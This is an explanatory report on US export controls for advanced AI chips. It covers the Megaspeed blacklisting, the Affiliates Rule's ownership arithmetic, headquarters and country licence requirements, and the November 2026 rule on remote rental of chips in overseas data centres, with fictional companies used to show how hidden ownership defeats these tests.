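Accounts of Alice Huang's position differ. The registry lists her as Megaspeed's director and managing director only from March to November 2023. But the US departments say agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, some 19 months later. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has no current role. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company did not answer questions about her job before then.

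These accounts could all be correct if she stayed on as a manager after leaving the board. A seller who checked the directors in 2024 would then have seen only Tan, while someone else was running the business. Her staying on would not prove that she still owned the company, or that a Chinese company did. Tan now signs statements as chairman and chief executive, though Liang says his whereabouts are unclear.

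US officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. Her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led Congress to examine whether Nvidia had given Megaspeed special treatment or confidential information. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government, and China calls the accusations groundless.

Tan could therefore have had some control over Megaspeed through his directorships, Alice Huang through her management role and Alibaba through its subsidiary's money. The headquarters requirement depends on the ultimate parent, so Apex's deposits would not by themselves have made Megaspeed a Chinese-headquartered buyer. To determine whether it was one, investigators would need to find out who owns or controls Swiftdata, probably from bank instructions, nominee agreements or the contracts behind the deposits.

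Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. A full count, with serial numbers and locations, would be good evidence of whether any chips had gone missing, but not of who was using the rest.

### Nvidia's account

Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, according to the Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today. The company had existed under another name since 2015, so the four days presumably run from its name change in March 2023. Four days is not long to check whether a partner with little business history has credible plans and customers.

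On 29 October 2026 Jensen Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual", even though Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 16 months earlier. On 1 December, after resigning and returning as chief executive in November, he told two House committees in a written statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He also said that he believed Nvidia had complied with every export control law, and that it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

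These statements could be true even if chips did reach China, because they concern what Nvidia knew and believed. This distinction matters for controls that depend on a seller's knowledge, which can include deliberately avoiding the facts. The interview that followed added little. Over nearly 12 hours, Huang largely answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

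Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China. Nvidia says it is cooperating with Congress and has responded to the government's request for documents about Megaspeed. Nvidia's internal messages from May and June 2025 may explain why it stopped selling to Megaspeed, which Huang still described as a normal customer more than a year later.

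## Ownership and headquarters tests in export rules

BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in November 2026, about two years after the Commerce Department opened its investigation. Whoever controls Megaspeed could register an eighth company within days. Under the rules in force in early December, the restrictions on the other seven would not automatically apply to the new company. To restrict it, BIS would have to discover it, gather evidence and publish its name.

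This gap comes from what DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) calls the "legally distinct" standard. A listing covers a company's branch offices, because a branch is part of the same legal person, but it doesn't cover a subsidiary with its own registration. A listed Chinese company that rents an office in Kuala Lumpur is still restricted there, but if it registers a Malaysian company to rent the same office, the listing doesn't apply to the new company.

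A seller that knows the subsidiary will pass the goods to the listed parent still needs a licence, because the parent is then a party to the deal. But the subsidiary has a strong incentive not to tell the seller.

### Names, percentages and headquarters

BIS can respond to a new subsidiary in three ways. It can add the company to the list by name, which gives sellers certainty but takes time and shows the group which company to abandon. It can restrict every company in which listed parties own more than a set percentage. Or it can disregard the list and base the restriction on where the company's ultimate parent is headquartered, as it has done for advanced chips since 2023.

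The table applies each method to four customers that want advanced chips. Two of the customers involve Larkspur, the fictional Hangzhou developer, which is not on the Entity List.

| Customer | Listing by name | 50% ownership rule | Headquarters rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary of Swiftdata, Megaspeed's listed Singapore parent | No licence until BIS names it | Licence | No licence, unless Swiftdata has a Chinese parent |
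| Malaysian subsidiary that Larkspur owns openly | No licence until BIS names it | No licence | Licence |
| Tamarind, which a clerk holds for Larkspur | No licence until BIS names it | No licence | Licence, but the papers hide the reason |
| Californian subsidiary of a listed Chinese group, buying in California | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The percentage rule and the headquarters rule cover different companies. A percentage rule works only if BIS has already listed someone, so it doesn't cover a Chinese developer that BIS has never noticed. The headquarters rule covers that developer, but only for advanced chips and related goods, and it doesn't cover a listed smuggler based in Singapore. Neither rule covers a purchase inside the United States, because that isn't an export.

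### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, adopted a percentage test. If one or more companies on the Entity List owned at least 50% of another company, that company automatically faced Entity List restrictions too. The rule applied the same test to the Military End User List, a separate BIS list. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and most of the new restrictions applied immediately (BIS, 2025).

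If a seller knew that a customer had a listed owner but could not determine the owner's share, the rule treated this as a "red flag", a warning sign that a seller must resolve before going ahead. The seller then had to get a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Thompson Coburn (2025) adds that the strictest of the possible licence requirements applied. This put the burden of a missing document on the people trading, who could at least try to obtain it.

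The rule was in force for six weeks. President Trump met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, and the White House published the terms of a trade deal on 1 November 2025. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November.

That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on that day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is suspended but not repealed, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS acts. According to the Federal Register, the original rule received 29 public comments. BIS did not consider them before extending the suspension, but says it will do so in later rulemaking.

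BIS can still list affiliates by name in the meantime. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, quotes BIS as saying it will "continue to evaluate" the unlisted affiliates of listed companies.

### The Treasury's older rule

BIS borrowed its ownership test from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers financial sanctions. Americans must freeze the assets of anyone on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals and generally may not deal with them. OFAC's 50 percent rule applies the same restrictions to any company in which people or companies on the list own half or more, even if the company itself is not listed.

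The two rules use the same arithmetic but have different consequences. Under OFAC's rule, an American bank has to freeze a covered company's money, and an American law firm usually can't work for it. Under the Affiliates Rule, the company could keep its bank account and lawyers, and lost access only to goods, software and technology subject to US export law. But export controls also apply to those goods abroad, so a Malaysian reseller with no American staff would have needed a BIS licence to pass a controlled server to a restricted affiliate.

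Banks have applied OFAC's percentage test for years, which suggests that it is workable. Server manufacturers may find it harder to apply because, unlike banks, they usually can't see money moving between a company and its owners.

### The arithmetic of ownership

Suppose BIS puts Larkspur on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule is in force. For each customer, the seller adds up the shares held by restricted owners:

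Restricted share = shares held by listed companies + shares held by companies that are restricted because of their owners

If the total is 50% or more, the customer is restricted too. The second term comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, which counts unlisted owners that are themselves restricted through ownership. A seller therefore works down a chain one company at a time and doesn't multiply the percentages.

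If Larkspur, a listed company, owns 60% of a Hong Kong company, the Hong Kong company is restricted. If the Hong Kong company in turn owns 60% of Tamarind, that whole stake counts, so Tamarind is restricted too, even though Larkspur's economic interest in Tamarind is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which is below the threshold.

The result can also go the other way. If Larkspur owned 49% of the Hong Kong company, and that company owned all of Tamarind, Larkspur's economic interest in Tamarind would rise to 49%. But the Hong Kong company would not be restricted, so none of its shares would count and Tamarind could buy freely. The test depends on whether a restricted owner holds at least half of each company in the chain, so two percentage points at the top can matter more than any holding below.

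Adding shares together also creates a sharp cutoff. Suppose Larkspur and a second listed company, Bramble, each own 25% of Tamarind. The total is exactly 50%, so Tamarind is restricted even if the two have never cooperated. If Bramble sells one percentage point to an unlisted investor, the total falls to 49%, below the cutoff. Ownership registers with a threshold of "more than 25%" might show neither of the original stakes, since each is exactly 25%.

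| Owners of Tamarind | Larkspur and Bramble's economic interest | Restricted share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Hong Kong company owns 60%; Larkspur owns 60% of that company | 36% | 60% | Restricted |
| A Hong Kong company owns 100%; Larkspur owns 49% of that company | 49% | 0% | Not restricted |
| Larkspur owns 25% and Bramble owns 25% | 50% | 50% | Restricted |
| Larkspur owns 25% and Bramble owns 24% | 49% | 49% | Not restricted |
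| Larkspur owns 49%; a clerk owns 51% for herself | 49% | 49% | Not restricted |
| Larkspur owns 49%; a clerk holds 51% for Larkspur | 100% | 100% | Restricted |

The last two rows could have identical public records, with the company registry showing Larkspur with 49% and the clerk with 51%. They differ in whether the clerk keeps the profits and votes as she likes, or has promised to do what Larkspur wants. If she signed a declaration that she holds the shares for Larkspur, an investigator might find it in a lawyer's safe, but a spoken agreement may leave no document to find.

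Ownership can be unclear even when every document is available. Larkspur might lend the clerk the money for her 51% and take an option to buy the shares for one dollar. Until Larkspur uses the option, she is the owner in name and perhaps in law, but she has no realistic prospect of profiting from the company. An ownership test works poorly here because it doesn't measure control, which is what matters. Including control in the test would catch more of these schemes, but applying it would take judgement rather than just adding up shareholdings.

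The red flag for unknown percentages would help only if the customer revealed a connection to a listed company. If the clerk held all of Tamarind's shares, the seller would see no listed owner and have no percentage to ask about.

With a headquarters test, the seller doesn't have to add up ownership stakes, but the other difficulties remain. A company with four equal shareholders in four countries may have no parent. A group can also register a new parent company in Singapore while its managers and engineers stay where they are, so the seller has to decide which office runs the business.

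### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies whether or not the buyer is found to have a Chinese owner. BIS considers all five countries to pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

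This is a serious obstacle for a company like Tamarind. In March 2025 its supplier needed a licence only if Tamarind had a Chinese parent, so Tamarind could avoid licensing by hiding the parent. Now the supplier needs a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia, and BIS can ask about the owners before anything ships, even if it has no reason to suspect the buyer.

An exclusion covers a recipient or end user whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transaction to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as applying to "qualifying" buyers, so being based in the United States may not be enough.

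The exclusion makes commercial sense because American cloud companies operate many data centres abroad and would otherwise send BIS a very large number of applications. It also brings back the question of whether the buyer is what it appears to be, which the country requirement had avoided.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Six days after the rule took effect, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two American customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners, RiCloud AI and Aivres. C4ADS, a research nonprofit in Washington, did the analysis, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026).

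RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose. It is an Nvidia "preferred partner", which gives it access to Nvidia's high-end chips and technical support. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is based in Shenzhen. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) notes that the US authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of any violation. RiCloud also does not appear to be a front in the way Tamarind is, since CBS worked largely from corporate filings that Nvidia could also have consulted.

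Nvidia's own filings class its sales to RiCloud as domestic, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. For export purposes that seems to be right, because the owner's nationality doesn't turn a sale within California into an export. (A seller who knows that an American customer plans an illegal export can still break the law by supplying it.)

What happens next depends on where RiCloud sends the machines:

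- If RiCloud ships servers to its own data centre in Malaysia, its San Jose headquarters might satisfy the new exclusion. But its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, so the 2023 headquarters rule should still require a licence.
- If it ships them to an independent Thai company, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the recipient is not American. It needs a licence under the five-country rule.
- If it ships them to an independent company in Taiwan, neither rule requires a licence, unless someone knows of a forbidden use or user.

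The last of these may be close to a real transaction. Deutscher reports that RiCloud recently agreed to lease Nvidia servers worth $120 million to a Taiwanese whisky company that made a profit of only $609,000 last year. At that rate, the lease would absorb almost 200 years of profit. The whisky company may have backers or plan to rent the servers out, and Deutscher doesn't say where the servers will be located. Still, a seller would want to know who was going to use them, and no ownership test would prompt that question, because this customer is odd for its line of business rather than its ownership.

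The investigation also reported that an executive at RiCloud or its parent has a degree from a university run by China's military. That might justify a closer look, but where a manager studied does not affect the result of any ownership-percentage or headquarters test.

RiCloud's open Chinese ownership would therefore probably stop it from using the exclusion to supply itself in Malaysia. A company that hid its owners would have a much better chance. Larkspur's founder could register Tamarind in Delaware, pay an American to hold the shares and rent an office in San Jose. On paper, Tamarind would have an American headquarters and no foreign parent, so its supplier could send servers to Tamarind's Malaysian data centre and would only have to file a report. No federal register would show the founder's name.

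The reports are the main safeguard against this. They should give BIS a list of American companies sending advanced chips to the five countries, and a six-month-old company in a rented office ought to stand out among the large cloud providers. But the reported shipments will not have needed BIS's permission.

American ownership does not guarantee honesty. CBS also examined Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling chips to China. Topmost's website describes it as an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner. In October, 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client it had reported to the authorities.

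### Inspur and Aivres

Aivres, the other company CBS named, shows how an affiliate of a group on the Entity List can keep trading openly. Its parent, Inspur, is one of China's largest server makers, and BIS added Inspur to the list in March 2023. Inspur's California business then changed its name to Aivres and kept the same offices and workforce, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*.

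The new name probably made little legal difference. Aivres could buy chips under either name because it was a separate company that BIS had not listed. But a new name does help with customers and suppliers, and with software that compares names against the Entity List.

Asia Times, citing the same investigation, reports that Aivres kept exporting after the listing. From April 2024 to February 2026 it sent Southeast Asian buyers at least $5.6 billion worth of technology, and computers with Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that. The recipients included Megaspeed, which placed its largest known hardware orders with Aivres, and Aolani, a Malaysian cloud provider. The eventual customers were Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

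Some accounts describe this as circumvention or diversion. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls it circumvention and mentions federal investigations. But the US government had not alleged any wrongdoing by late November, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達加州客戶受到質疑* (2026). If Chinese companies rented servers that stayed in Malaysia, US rules at the time mostly did not cover the arrangement.

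Aivres passes each test for a different reason. BIS has not named it. The 50% test is suspended, and Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes that test as covering only *non-US* companies, so it would not have applied to Aivres, a Californian company, even when it was in force. The headquarters rule applies to the recipient of an export, but Aivres receives its chips inside the United States. When Aivres ships a server abroad, it is the exporter, and the rule applies to the customer's headquarters.

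BIS may not be able to solve this by putting Aivres on the Entity List. The underlying law provides for a list of "foreign persons", and a company incorporated in California is not normally one. The agency has other powers, including orders that take away an American company's right to export, but those require evidence of a violation.

Inspur's exact share in Aivres is also uncertain. Deutscher calls Aivres a subsidiary, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* says only that "some claim" Inspur owns part of it. The fuller text on 3DTested says Aivres does not publish its ownership structure. If Aivres were a Singapore company and the Affiliates Rule were in force, a seller who knew Inspur had a stake but could not find out its size would need a licence.

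Under the five-country rule, Aivres now needs a licence to send advanced servers to a Malaysian cloud provider, regardless of who owns Aivres, unless the provider has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. This crude, country-based rule therefore restricts a trade that the ownership tests could not restrict.

CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (4 December 2026) described another Nvidia partner, in Southeast Asia, that is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese organisations. A government's minority stake would not trigger a 50% rule, which counts only listed owners, and would not by itself mean that the company is headquartered in China. Supplying controlled goods to the four organisations would require a licence, but doing other business with them might not.

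### Cost and blocked sales

Tracing owners is more work than checking a name. A seller has to identify every shareholder, then the shareholders' shareholders, often from registers that it cannot read. BIS's paperwork estimate of 29.7 minutes per licence application covers completing the form but not finding out who owns a company.

Defenders of the Affiliates Rule can reply that large exporters already trace owners for the Treasury's rule and can buy the ownership data. This argument is convincing for AI servers, which cost about $250,000 each, because a thorough check adds very little to the price. It is less convincing for the rule as a whole, which also covered ordinary electronic parts. A distributor that sells thousands of cheap components to hundreds of customers can't spend two days checking each customer.

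A percentage test also blocks innocent companies. Since the threshold is "at least" 50%, it covers an equal joint venture between a listed Chinese group and a Japanese carmaker, even if the Japanese partner runs the factory. The joint venture's suppliers could apply for a licence, but BIS would usually presume that it should refuse. Raising the threshold to 51% would exempt the joint venture, but it would also let any listed group avoid the rule by holding only 50% of its next subsidiary. BIS could instead keep the threshold and grant licences more readily where an independent partner is in charge, but it would then have to investigate who that partner is.

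Sellers may also block more than the law requires. In late November Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to four Southeast Asian countries, although BIS had required licences rather than imposing a ban. Deutscher says it is unclear whether the halt is temporary. A seller that has just seen a large customer added to the Entity List may reasonably decide that some sales aren't worth the risk, but the halt also cuts off honest buyers in those countries.

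### China's response and the treatment of partners

China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, on 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. It agreed to suspend their worldwide application in exchange for the suspension of the rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The two governments have kept their concessions in step. When BIS extended its suspension in November 2026, China suspended its export controls on 16 American companies for another two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. (China had imposed those in April 2025, before the Affiliates Rule existed.)

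Critics can fairly say that a rule which provokes a cut in rare-earth supplies may do more harm than it prevents. Supporters can answer that the United States got something valuable in return for suspending the rule. That is a reason to have a rule to bargain with, but a suspended rule doesn't stop any shipments. Meanwhile, sellers have to be ready to trace owners again in January without knowing whether they will need to.

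Fear of retaliation has not stopped BIS altogether. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS issued the November 2026 chip rule on the day Trump left on a trip that included a meeting with Xi. The rule also came amid reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

The five countries have a different complaint. Thailand is a US treaty ally and Singapore a close defence partner, yet their companies now need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without one. Singapore's government responded mildly, saying it was consulting affected companies and did "not condone" using links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

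In court cases, prosecutors describe repeated shipments through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which supports BIS's case for extra scrutiny of that route. The cases give much less support to the exemption for American buyers, because Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and could narrow the exemption by requiring American buyers to prove who owns them before they ship.

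## Renting restricted chips from overseas data centres

A Chinese AI developer can use restricted chips without owning or importing them. It can rent them from a data centre in Jakarta or Osaka, send its data there and download the trained model. Until November 2026, US export rules mostly allowed this, so Chinese companies could rent openly. A new control now requires a licence for large rentals, which gives some of these companies a reason to hide their identity.

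### Why the rules for goods did not cover renting

An export, a reexport and an in-country transfer all involve an item that moves or changes its user. BIS treated renting a computer as a service, since the customer gets the results of calculations while the owner keeps the machine. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, BIS considered that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without causing an export, provided that no code or controlled technology was transferred.

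BIS wrote the 2009 opinion 13 years before the first broad controls on AI chips. The distinction between goods and services matters much less in practice for AI, because a model trained in Malaysia works just as well in Hangzhou.

A supplier that rented out chips could need a licence if it knew that they would help to develop weapons or support military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies did not normally fall under this requirement.

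### The parties to a rental

Suppose that Larkspur, the fictional Hangzhou developer, wants to rent 1,000 H100 chips in Malaysia through Tamarind, its front company. Up to five parties may be involved:

| Party | Role | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys the servers and rents them out in bulk | Who the reseller's customers are |
| Data-centre landlord | Supplies the building, power and cooling | Who uses the servers |
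| Cloud reseller | Rents a block of servers and sells access to it | Who owns Tamarind, or who gives it orders |
| Contracting company (Tamarind) | Signs the contract and pays | Little, since it is part of the scheme |
| Actual user (Larkspur) | Trains its model on the servers | Little that matters here |

One company often fills several of these roles. When different companies fill them, each normally deals only with its neighbours in the chain. The reseller may also refuse to name its customers to the chip owner because the owner might try to win their business.

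The riskiest link is between the reseller and Tamarind. The contract names a Malaysian company, but Larkspur's engineers in Hangzhou log in. The rental involves no shipment for customs to inspect, and an inspector who visits the data centre will find every server where it should be. However, Larkspur has to keep logging in and Tamarind has to keep paying, so the reseller has months to notice something odd. A manufacturer that sells a server, by contrast, may never hear from the buyer again.

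### Rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, the Californian server maker partly owned by Inspur, had sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with 72 chips in each, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat owned the machines and INF Tech was the customer. The price was about $3.1 million a rack, close to what Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay Aivres for its newer GB300 modules.

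Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a much bigger arrangement in Japan. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured the use of most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing data. The contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion and went through an intermediary. If they cover all 15,000 chips for three years, the price is about $3 per chip per hour. Datasection's first site for the chips was in Osaka, and it planned another in Sydney.

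A smaller rental in Malaysia involved a company set up for the purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training an AI model. Their employer, an AI developer the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. The developer first signed through a Singapore subsidiary. The data centre later asked for a different arrangement, so the developer registered a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent.

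On the public evidence, all three rentals were probably lawful at the time. The chips were outside China, their owners were not Chinese, and BIS did not treat remote use as an export. The developer in Malaysia probably did not legally need a new local company, although using one made its Chinese ownership harder to see. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed are harder to judge because nobody has established who controlled Megaspeed.

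The total amount of computing that Chinese companies rented is unclear. BIS gave no figure when it announced the new control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

### How section 744.24 works

The control took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of the export regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.24). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen another agency write a BIS rule (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

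News reports often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) does so, for example. That is not quite how it works. BIS has kept the old idea that an export needs an item, and it regulates the chips according to how their owner will use them. A supplier needs a licence if all of these are true:

- It exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips or the computers containing them.
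- It knows at that time that a data centre will use them to supply computing to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country.
- The computing supplied to such customers exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

As under the older controls, a supplier can't avoid having knowledge by refusing to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries, which is a wider search than the licence test requires. A 10% Chinese shareholder would not make a Malaysian customer's ultimate parent Chinese, but a careful provider would still have to find that shareholder and ask what else they control.

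BIS already applied the headquarters test to chip buyers and has now extended it to customers who use chips remotely without ever receiving them. The test also covers indirect access, so a licence is still required when a Chinese customer goes through a reseller rather than dealing directly with the data centre.

The limit also applies across **linked data centres**, so an operator can't avoid it simply by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

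A **change of use** after delivery can also require a licence. Suppose an Indonesian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local banks, loses the banks as customers and offers the chips to Larkspur a year later. This counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips stay in the same building, so the operator needs a licence that the original exporter did not. A company that buys the chips second-hand has the same duty. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not remove the requirement, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

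Data centres that already supplied this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". The main threat therefore seems to be losing access to new chips, which matters a great deal to a cloud company that has to replace its hardware every few years. BIS will review applications case by case, so some of these rentals may continue legally.

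The control does not apply to **commercial recommender systems**, which choose the products and videos that online shops and social media companies show users. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the computing must be used only for these systems and that the exception comes with reporting duties. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than advanced AI models, but both run on the same chips. ByteDance has an obvious use for thousands of chips in recommending videos, and it also develops language models. Someone who saw only the contract and the power bill would have trouble telling which it was running.

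BIS has few ways to compel a foreign data centre directly, so the rule also contains threats against governments. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export system.

### The limit in chips

Aggregate TPP is a sum. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile tell licence applicants to calculate it by adding up the TPP of each chip. If every chip is the same, the limit is:

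Number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

For the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, this is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760. The limit falls quickly for newer chips:

| Chip | TPP of each chip | Chips within the limit | Complete machines within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | 759 | 94 servers with 8 chips |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 | 41 servers with 8 chips |
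| GB200 | About 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks with 72 chips |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks with 72 chips |

The GB300 has a high TPP because it is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, and TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. Therefore, although 200 GB300s and 759 H100s are both at the legal limit, a customer who trains models with 16-bit numbers would get about a third less computing from the GB300s.

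The rentals in Indonesia and Japan were far above the limit. INF Tech's 2,304 chips have a combined TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit. Datasection's 15,000 chips total at least 540 million, or 45 times the limit. If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s, that rental was about three times the limit.

A developer can still do a lot below the limit, because it restricts the number of chips but not how long the customer uses them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 759 H100s could supply that in about five months. V3 is now an old model, and the best current ones take much more computing. The limit would therefore slow a leading developer considerably, but a developer willing to wait could still train a useful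 model.

A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly, but well for answering users' questions, which the providers can handle separately. The limit therefore restricts training models much more than running them.

### What a hidden parent does to the count

Official and legal descriptions of the limit differ on whether it applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to computing supplied to "an entity" in one sentence and to "companies" in the next few. Wiley's summary uses the singular and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. A cautious operator would apply the limit to the total computing it supplies to all its Chinese customers.

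The choice between separate and combined counting matters most for honest customers. Suppose Larkspur and Bramble, an unrelated Chinese developer, each openly rent 500 H100s from the same Malaysian data centre. Each uses 7.9 million TPP, which is within the limit, but their total of 15.8 million exceeds it. Separate counting would let a data centre fill a building with Chinese tenants, none of which needed a licence, but under a combined count Bramble could lose its service because Larkspur had moved in.

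Hidden ownership defeats either method:

| Customers and H100s rented | Chinese use on paper | Actual Chinese use | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur 500, Bramble 500 | 15.8 million | 15.8 million | Only if the operator has to add customers together |
| Larkspur 500, Tamarind 500 for Larkspur | 7.9 million | 15.8 million | Yes, but not on paper |
| Tamarind 5,000 for Larkspur | 0 | 79 million | Yes, but not on paper |
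| Larkspur 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.6 million | 12.6 million | Yes |

In the second row, counting customers separately wouldn't help Larkspur, because the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company and Tamarind's 500 chips are for Larkspur. But the operator would have to know that the chips are for Larkspur. In the third row, the operator sees a large Malaysian customer with no apparent Chinese connection, so it has nothing to add up.

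The operator can measure exactly how many chips Tamarind uses but has no reliable way to decide whether they count toward the total, so a more precise limit would not solve this problem. If Tamarind deceives the operator completely, the operator probably lacks the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement, and Larkspur can keep training.

### The dispute over earlier deals

The rule's introduction also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. This worries operators because a deal that needed a licence in 2025 does not become lawful if BIS grants one in 2027.

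Much may depend on the meaning of the word "for". BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension" of an existing requirement that suppliers get a licence before exporting advanced chips *for* a company headquartered in China. If an Indonesian company orders racks because a Chinese customer has already agreed to rent them, BIS could argue that the racks were for that customer from the start. The 2009 opinion would be a weak defence because it covered the service a data centre provides, not the earlier sale of hardware to it.

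Operators can reasonably point out that BIS told the industry twice that cloud computing was outside the regulations, and that companies invested billions of dollars on that understanding. If most large rentals had already needed a licence, it is hard to see why BIS would write a new control for them and allow 90 days to comply. BIS also advised in May 2026 that honest data-centre operators that otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using chips they had already installed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

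A sensible rule would distinguish a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese tenant from one that bought them on a Chinese company's instructions. Many real deals would fall between the two. A bank might refuse to lend for servers until the borrower has a signed customer, so an ordinary cloud company could also sign a Chinese tenant before ordering any chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

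The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the export regulations, gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to that list. The bill would not ban any rental by itself, but it would let BIS regulate the service directly, without having to find a transfer of chips.

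The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had not become law by 4 December, when *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), listed it among legislation "on the way". If it is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

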